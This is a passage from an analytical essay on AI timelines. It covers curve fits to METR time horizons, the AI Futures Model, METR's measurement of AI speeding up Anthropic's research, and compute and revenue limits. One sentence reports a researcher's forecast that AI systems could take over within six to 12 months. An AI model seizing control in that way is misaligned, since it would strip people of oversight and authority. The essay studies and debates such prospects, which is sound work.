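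The authors graded their own scenario, which gave them considerable freedom, especially with predictions that had no numbers. Others can check the quantitative results in a public spreadsheet, but readers questioned several of the grades for verbal predictions. One asked how the authors could say the leading company was up to two months ahead without naming it. Another noted that the original graph seemed to give Agent-1, OpenBrain's system of late 2025, an 80% time horizon of between a week and a month. No real system was close to that, yet the authors had marked most of the predictions about Agent-1 as correct.

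A third reader objected to the verdict that AI's ability to help make biological weapons was "on track". That verdict was based on OpenAI and Anthropic moving to stricter safety levels, but the companies had done so partly as a precaution. Anthropic had said only that it couldn't rule out the need for more protection. The 65% came from the quantitative predictions, so none of these verdicts affected it, but they supported the judgement that the world was still on roughly the same path.

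The authors admit that some of their predictions were easy. Their description of how companies train AI systems to follow written rules was already true when they published it. In *sorenj s shortform*, sorenj remarks that during the slow second half of 2025 the world was still in the part of the story that was easy to predict. Accurate predictions for 2025 were therefore only weak evidence for the authors' view over one in which AI stalls before it can automate research. Lifland has argued that useful evidence should appear before the two views' predictions fully diverge, though it will need careful interpretation. METR's study is the kind of evidence he meant, if its central estimate holds up.

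The method also lacks a rule for deciding when the scenario has failed. Its third step is to check whether events are "roughly on track", but it doesn't say how far they can stray, so a grader can answer every missed date by lowering the multiplier. For example, *My AI Predictions for 2027* (2025) rejects the scenario's prediction that by July 2027 AI will make a game of 2025 quality in a month. At 75% of the scenario's pace, that prediction isn't due until April 2028. If no such game exists in July 2027, the original prediction will have failed, but the adjusted one will still have nine months to run. A fair test would set the multiplier, and the events that would require abandoning the scenario, before July 2027.

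## What do the models that fit the record say about the next few years?

Changing a scenario's pace changes only when its events happen. But other sequences of events also fit what has happened so far, and some lead to very different outcomes by 2028.

### Three curves with the same past

Suppose the 50% time horizon was one hour in February 2025. On a steady exponential, it then doubles every four months. An S-shaped curve begins with almost the same growth but levels off at a ceiling, here 200 hours:

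S-curve = exponential / (1 + exponential / ceiling).

On an accelerating curve, the first doubling takes five months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. These are the horizons in hours:

| Date | Steady exponential | S-curve | Accelerating curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| February 2026 | 8 | 7.7 | 6.1 |
| October 2026 | 32 | 28 | 29 |
| February 2027 | 64 | 48 | 74 |
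| February 2028 | 512 | 144 | 4,300 |

The S-curve, the exponential and the accelerating curve stay within a factor of about 1.5 of one another for two years, which is too close to distinguish using METR's measurements. A year later, the projected time horizon is between three and four weeks of work on the S-curve, three months on the exponential and two years on the accelerating curve.

The accelerating curve would reach infinity in April 2029, because its infinitely many doublings take only 50 months in total. No real quantity can do that, so anyone who uses such a curve needs to explain where it stops applying. Similarly, anyone who uses the S-curve needs to explain what causes its ceiling, such as a shortage of money, chips or training data. Past scores alone provide little evidence about either limit, so the choice between the curves depends mostly on what one thinks causes progress.

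### The S-curve of February 2026

*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, a preprint by three researchers at the University of Pennsylvania, fitted an S-curve to METR's data on 15 leading systems. Growth on such a curve is fastest at its midpoint, the inflection point, and slows afterwards. The fit put that point at 6 June 2025, eight months before the preprint appeared.

The S-curve matched the data much more closely than METR's exponential did, with a mean squared error of 27 compared with 340. If the unit is minutes, those are typical misses of about 5 and 18 minutes. The comparison is biased toward the S-curve because the researchers fitted it to the horizons themselves, whereas METR fitted its exponential to their logarithms. If a curve predicts three minutes for a system with a three-second horizon, the error is trivial in minutes but a factor of 60 on a logarithmic scale.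 The researchers acknowledge that the comparison is unfair and that they tested every curve on the data they had fitted it to.

An S-curve reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point. GPT-5 came out two months after that point and had a horizon of about 2.3 hours on METR's original tasks, so the ceiling must have been under five hours. METR later measured Claude Opus 4.6, released in the same month as the preprint, at 12 hours. Even the lower end of its interval, 5.3 hours, is above that ceiling. METR's change of tasks explains little of the gap, since it raised the estimate for Opus 4.5 only from 289 to 320 minutes.

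The preprint also contains a second model, which treats ability as a product:

horizon = constant × base ability × (1 + weight × reasoning ability).

In this model, base ability and reasoning ability follow separate S-curves. The fit put the inflection point at 21 November 2024 for base ability and 6 June 2026 for reasoning. A product of several staggered S-curves can provably look roughly exponential until the last of them passes its midpoint, and then it levels off. On this view, a series of breakthroughs produced the long exponential trend, which will end unless someone makes another.

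The second model stays close to METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026 and then flattens. Extending the old seven-month trend from Claude 3.7 Sonnet or GPT-5 gives a horizon of roughly five to seven hours on that date. METR's result for Claude Mythos Preview in May was already at least 16 hours, so both the model and the seven-month exponential were too low even before the plateau was due to begin.

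Nobody can check the plateau against METR's time horizons, because METR's chart ends with Mythos Preview, as Nguyen and Fithian note. Anthropic's internal capability index, described below, has risen faster since October 2025, which counts against a plateau. But the index doesn't measure time horizons and covers only one company.

The preprint's stated aim is to show how fragile exponential forecasts are, not to provide a rigorous forecast. A later version for the ICML machine-learning conference, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*, turns the original title's question into a statement, and its abstract still says that the inflection point has passed. Later measurements contradict that claim for the simple S-curve, but not the general warning about exponential forecasts.

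Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* makes the best-known reply (a sigmoid is an S-curve). Every exponential eventually flattens, but not necessarily when someone happens to be studying it. Forecasters of solar power, for instance, predicted year after year that its growth was about to level off, and it kept growing. The post argues that anyone who expects AI to level off should explain what will stop it, or else fall back on Lindy's law, a rule for processes that we don't understand. If a trend has lasted *t* years, the rule gives

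chance that it lasts another *s* years = t / (t + s).

If the AI trend is counted from 2019, it has lasted seven years and has a 22% chance of ending within two more. But the post says to count from the last time the trend changed shape, and on three of Epoch AI's four measures it changed when reasoning systems appeared in September 2024. Counting from then gives about a 47% chance of another change within two years. The rule doesn't indicate whether that change would slow progress down or speed it up.

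### The models that remain

The simplest model that fits the record extrapolates the growth in the time horizon. It assumes that whatever has driven the trend since 2024 will continue, without explaining what that is. For Opus 4.6, a four-month doubling time predicted a horizon much closer to the measured 12 hours than a seven-month doubling time did, though the prediction was still too low. Starting from that measurement, a four-month doubling time gives a horizon of about 80 hours at the end of 2026 and 620 hours, or nearly four months of work, at the end of 2027.

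The straight-line rise in the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) looks gentler than the exponential growth in time horizons, but the two are largely the same trend on different scales and shouldn't count as separate pieces of evidence. Naam cites a rule of thumb that the 80% time horizon doubles with every five ECI points. At 14 or 15 points a year, the horizon would double about every four months.

Using a trend in time horizons to predict when research will be automated requires an assumption about how long a horizon is needed. In April, Kokotajlo thought an Automated Coder would need an 80% horizon of about one working year. Mythos Preview's was about four hours, which is nine doublings short. If the horizon keeps doubling every four months, that would take three years, and the Automated Coder would arrive in about spring 2029.

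The AI Futures Model, which Kokotajlo, Lifland and others published in December 2025, can give earlier dates because it accounts for AI automating research. In the model, AI takes over more coding and gets better at "research taste", roughly the skill of choosing which experiments to run, as effective compute grows. Both speed up the search for better algorithms, which increases effective compute further.

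In August 2026 the AI Futures Project added a simpler version based on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. It assumes that the uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's estimates were an uplift of 2 at the time, a doubling time of five months and an uplift of 20 for the Automated Coder, which gives

5 × log₂((20 − 1) / (2 − 1)) ≈ 21 months,

or about May 2028. The starting uplift matters a great deal. Anthropic's staff had put theirs at about 4, which would bring the date forward to September 2027. Kokotajlo's rough lower bound of 1.04, from a METR experiment, would move it to spring 2030.

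The model correctly predicted that AI would speed up research, but even its most aggressive version gave less than a 4% chance to the acceleration that METR's November study implies. Lifland and colleagues then kept only the simulated futures that matched that acceleration. In these, the median date is February 2027 for a "Superhuman AI Researcher", the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. When they also required AI's contribution to have been a factor of only 1.2 in May, the median date moved later.

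Filtering assumes that the model's structure is right and only its numbers were wrong. A model that gave 4% to what happened may need a different structure, and Lifland and colleagues hadn't settled on an explanation when they published. They also tried simpler methods:

| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 |
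| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much research AI automates | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Davidson's simplified model of an AI-driven takeoff | 2027 |

These methods agree partly because they share evidence. Most draw on what Anthropic and its staff report, or on METR's study of the same company, so an error in that evidence could make them all wrong.

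Forecasts of slower progress come from two separate ideas. The philosopher Toby Ord expects noticeable slowing from 2027 because the recent gains have become expensive. That slowdown could affect both benchmark scores and usefulness. Ege Erdil, who expects AGI to take decades, doubts that benchmark scores translate into the ability to replace workers, so he could be right even if scores keep rising quickly. The record has tested neither idea thoroughly, because Ord's slowdown isn't due yet and benchmark scores can't show whether Erdil is right.

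The members of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel give dates but don't share an explanation for them. In spring 2026, the panel's median expert expected AGI in 2050, assuming it arrives before 2100. The panel's forecasts on short-term AI questions had mostly been too low. This is only a weak reason to suspect that 2050 is too late, because accuracy on short-term questions has shown no clear connection with long-term views.

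### Comparing like with like

| Who and when | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Likely in 2027, without a deliberate slowdown |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI able to automate all white-collar work | 35–65% before 2028, on the same condition |
| Kokotajlo, April 2026 | AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | About mid-2029 |
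| Lifland, April 2026 | The same | About mid-2033 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts, spring 2026 | AI better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Machines that outperform people at every task | 2047 |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Full automation of labour | 2116 |

Some of these differences arise because the forecasts use different milestones. A company could have a superhuman AI researcher well before machines could do every job, especially physical ones. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that robots succeed at only 12% of real household tasks. But Sarma and colleagues found that people with similar training often disagree strongly even when they use the same definition and data.

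The spring forecasts show such a disagreement. Lifland's date was 17 years earlier than the median of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, even though his milestone compares AI with top experts and the panel's compares it with the 90th percentile, a lower bar. The panel's median would be even later if it included futures in which AGI comes after 2100 or never, so the conditions don't explain the gap either. The median panel member gave an 80% chance of AGI before 2100, so the chance of it by 2050, the panel's median date, is only about 40% (0.8 × 0.5).

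The November forecasts are more recent than the panel's and predict earlier dates, and the panel hasn't had a chance to respond to METR's study. Other readers of that study changed their forecasts less than Lifland and colleagues did. Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and would be surprised, but not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He also reports a much more alarming forecast from Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, who thinks AI systems could take over within six to 12 months.

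### Is AI speeding up its own development?

AI can speed up research without the speed-up sustaining itself. Each improvement makes the next one faster to find, because better AI helps with the work, but also harder, because researchers have already made the easy improvements. Roughly,

time for next doubling = time for last doubling × (added difficulty / added speed).

If each doubling of ability makes research 1.3 times as fast and the remaining problems 1.17 times as hard, each doubling takes 90% as long as the one before, as on the accelerating curve above. If the two numbers are swapped, each doubling takes 11% longer, so progress would slow down even though AI would still be speeding up research.

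The best evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), whose central measurement uses Anthropic's version of the ECI. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that scores on it have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks that would stop further acceleration.

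METR's estimate of the speed-up falls to 1.4 when it includes systems from every developer, and ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 under different methods, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the speed-up. Alternatively, Anthropic may have tuned its systems less closely to benchmarks than its rivals did. If the speed-up is 1.4 and AI accounts for 80% of it, AI contributes a factor of about 1.3 (1.4^0.8) instead of the 1.7 that Lifland and colleagues used.

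The cause of the acceleration is also disputed. METR is confident that it didn't come from faster growth in training compute. Naam reports that the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano attribute much of it to faster growth in spending and other inputs. Both could be right if the extra money went to staff, data and experiments instead of larger training runs. METR judges that AI now accounts for most of the acceleration, but this applies mainly to recent months, because METR thinks other factors probably contributed in late 2025.

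Companies' own measures give higher numbers, but they often measure something else. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic staff using its most capable internal system thought they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. If their productivity really rose that much while AI made overall progress only 1.7 times as fast, then something else, such as computing power for experiments, must limit the pace. On a simple power law, the exponent would be

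log 1.7 / log 12 ≈ 0.21,

and doubling productivity again, to 24 times, would raise the pace only from 1.7 to about 2. The other possibility is that staff greatly overestimate their productivity. In either case, forecasters shouldn't use the figure of 12 as a measure of how fast AI is improving.

Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that many of METR's conclusions match his own but that it's hard to say exactly how much AI speeds up research, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He promised a report with the company's own analysis. In a separate review of Anthropic's August risk report (2026), METR found it plausible that the company's mid-July systems had already crossed its early-warning threshold for automated research.

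METR's study surprised people who follow this question closely. Zvi notes that Ryan Greenblatt, a prominent forecaster of AI research, had expected AI to make progress only 1.15 to 1.3 times as fast this year. I think the study makes a speed-up from AI very likely, but it doesn't show that the speed-up will sustain itself. To estimate the two numbers in the formula above, METR would have to repeat the measurement and see whether each gain in ability still produces as large a gain in speed.

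### Can spending keep growing?

Spending on the largest training run has grown by a factor of about 2.6 a year. Training GPT-4.5 cost roughly $400 million in early 2025, so at that rate the largest run would cost about $7 billion in early 2028, $48 billion in 2030 and over $300 billion in 2032. Companies can probably afford $7 billion, so the cost of a single run is unlikely to stop progress before 2028.

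Total spending could become a limit sooner. Nvidia's revenue has been doubling annually, and its latest quarterly figure of $115.8 billion comes to about $460 billion a year. Three more doublings would take it to $3.7 trillion a year by late 2029. Customers would have to be able to pay that much for chips, and each doubling also needs more electricity and factories.

The cost of training AI to reason may matter even sooner. If this training takes up 1% of the compute for a new system, a company can increase it tenfold and raise the total by only 9%. Once it takes up half, the same increase multiplies the total by 5.5. Companies can make the first kind of increase only once, so Ord and others expect progress to slow when it runs out. Ord also points out that companies can keep raising time horizons by spending more on each answer, and a test that ignores cost may not show how much that spending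 has grown.

Whether companies can pay depends partly on revenue, which has grown faster than most forecasters expected. The AI Futures Project finds that the leading developer's yearly revenue rate has risen tenfold for every 15 ECI points, which at the current pace means tenfold each year. Starting from about $20 billion at the end of 2025, the two possible growth rates give:

| End of year | Tenfold a year | Fivefold a year |
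|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $200 billion | $100 billion |
| 2027 | $2 trillion | $500 billion |
| 2028 | $20 trillion | $2.5 trillion |

World output is a little over $100 trillion, so tenfold annual revenue growth can't last through 2028 unless AI has transformed the economy by then. The AI Futures Project expects a slowdown and assumes that revenue will grow five to seven times a year. Even fivefold growth would bring in enough by 2028 to pay for very large training runs. Continued revenue growth therefore supports the fast forecasts, because it removes the funding limit that some slow forecasts rely on.

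### Does usefulness follow the scores?

Naam makes the strongest case that benchmark results don't carry over to real work. Using data that OpenAI and Google have published about their own work, he estimates that AI can complete real tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google with 80% reliability. Horizons estimated from benchmark scores are 33 times as long for OpenAI and 41 times as long for Google. His OpenAI figure is already higher than the company's own because he allowed for ambiguous or impossible tasks.

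Part of the gap comes from using different people's working time to measure task length. METR times skilled programmers who are new to the task, while a company's own experts might do the same work up to ten times as fast. A task that takes an OpenAI researcher 16 minutes could therefore take one of METR's programmers more than two hours. If the full factor of ten applied, the remaining gap would be about three or four times. That is close to Redwood's earlier estimate of a gap of only two or three times between METR's tasks and ordinary work at AI companies.

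A constant gap would delay automation but not prevent it. Making up a factor of 33 takes about five doublings, or 20 months at the four-month rate. Naam's more important claim is that the gap is growing. If that continues, extending the benchmark trend will give dates that are too early by a growing margin. But the claim is based on slow progress at OpenAI between June and October, and a few months at one company are weak evidence for a lasting trend.

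High reliability is also harder to reach than the headline horizons suggest. Margondai and colleagues cite Ord's finding that METR's results fit a model in which a system has a constant chance of failing in each minute of a task. In that case,

chance of success = 0.5^(length of task / 50% horizon).

Margondai and colleagues put the 80% horizon at about a quarter of the 50% horizon, although the formula gives closer to a third. At 99% reliability, the formula gives only one-seventieth of the 50% horizon, so a system with a 50% horizon of 16 hours would complete 14-minute tasks 99% of the time. The shorter horizon matters much more when nobody will check the work than when a computer or a colleague can check it easily.

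Revenue is the main evidence on the other side. Customers paid far more for AI in 2025 than forecasters expected, while benchmark scores were closer to the forecasts, so AI's usefulness didn't obviously lag behind its scores that year. But sales can also grow because more people use AI for small tasks, or because companies devote more of their chips to serving customers, so high revenue doesn't show that AI can replace a researcher.

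### What each model expects to see

The models can share many predictions for 2027, so the most informative observations are those that are likely under only one model. The thresholds below follow from the current rates described above, and no forecaster has committed to them.

| Model | Observation that would favour it | Why its rivals make this unlikely |
|---|---|---|
| Continued growth | The best ECI score rises by 13–17 points in both 2027 and 2028, and AI takes over longer real tasks at the same rate | Self-sustaining research implies faster growth, limits on compute imply slower growth, and a weak link implies that real work lags |
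| AI Futures Model | The best ECI score rises by over 30 points within 12 months by the end of 2028, with no matching jump in training compute | Without feedback from AI research, nothing in the other models would double the rate |
| Limits on compute (Ord) | The best ECI score rises by less than 7 points in 2028, although companies are still trying to go as fast as they can | The other trend-based models expect at least twice as much |
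| Weak link to real work (Erdil, Naam) | Scores keep rising at the current rate, but at the end of 2027 the 80% horizon on AI companies' own work is still under an hour | At a four-month doubling time, OpenAI's 16 minutes would become about three hours |
| Forecasting Research Institute's panel | Results on new benchmarks in 2027 fall evenly above and below the panel's medians | Models that continue the current trend imply that most results will again be above them |

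The last observation separates the panel from Ord's view less well than from the other views, because an early slowdown would also bring scores down towards the panel's forecasts. The ECI observations need a fixed version of the index, because Epoch AI changed its method in November. They should also include unreleased systems where possible, since Anthropic's best systems of 2026 were internal.

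Less specific observations can already be hard to use. Sarma and colleagues suggest that planners who assume AGI is far off should reconsider once AI can complete weeks-long software projects on its own. Redwood's author has arguably already seen this, but only for projects that are easy to check.

A deliberate slowdown could also make a model that predicts fast progress look wrong. In September, Dario Amodei called for the industry to slow down, and the Indian Express reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind supported him. If companies slow down in 2027, scores could flatten much as Ord expects, but for political reasons. The forecasts by Lifland and colleagues assume no such slowdown, so a missed date would count against them only if companies had not slowed down.
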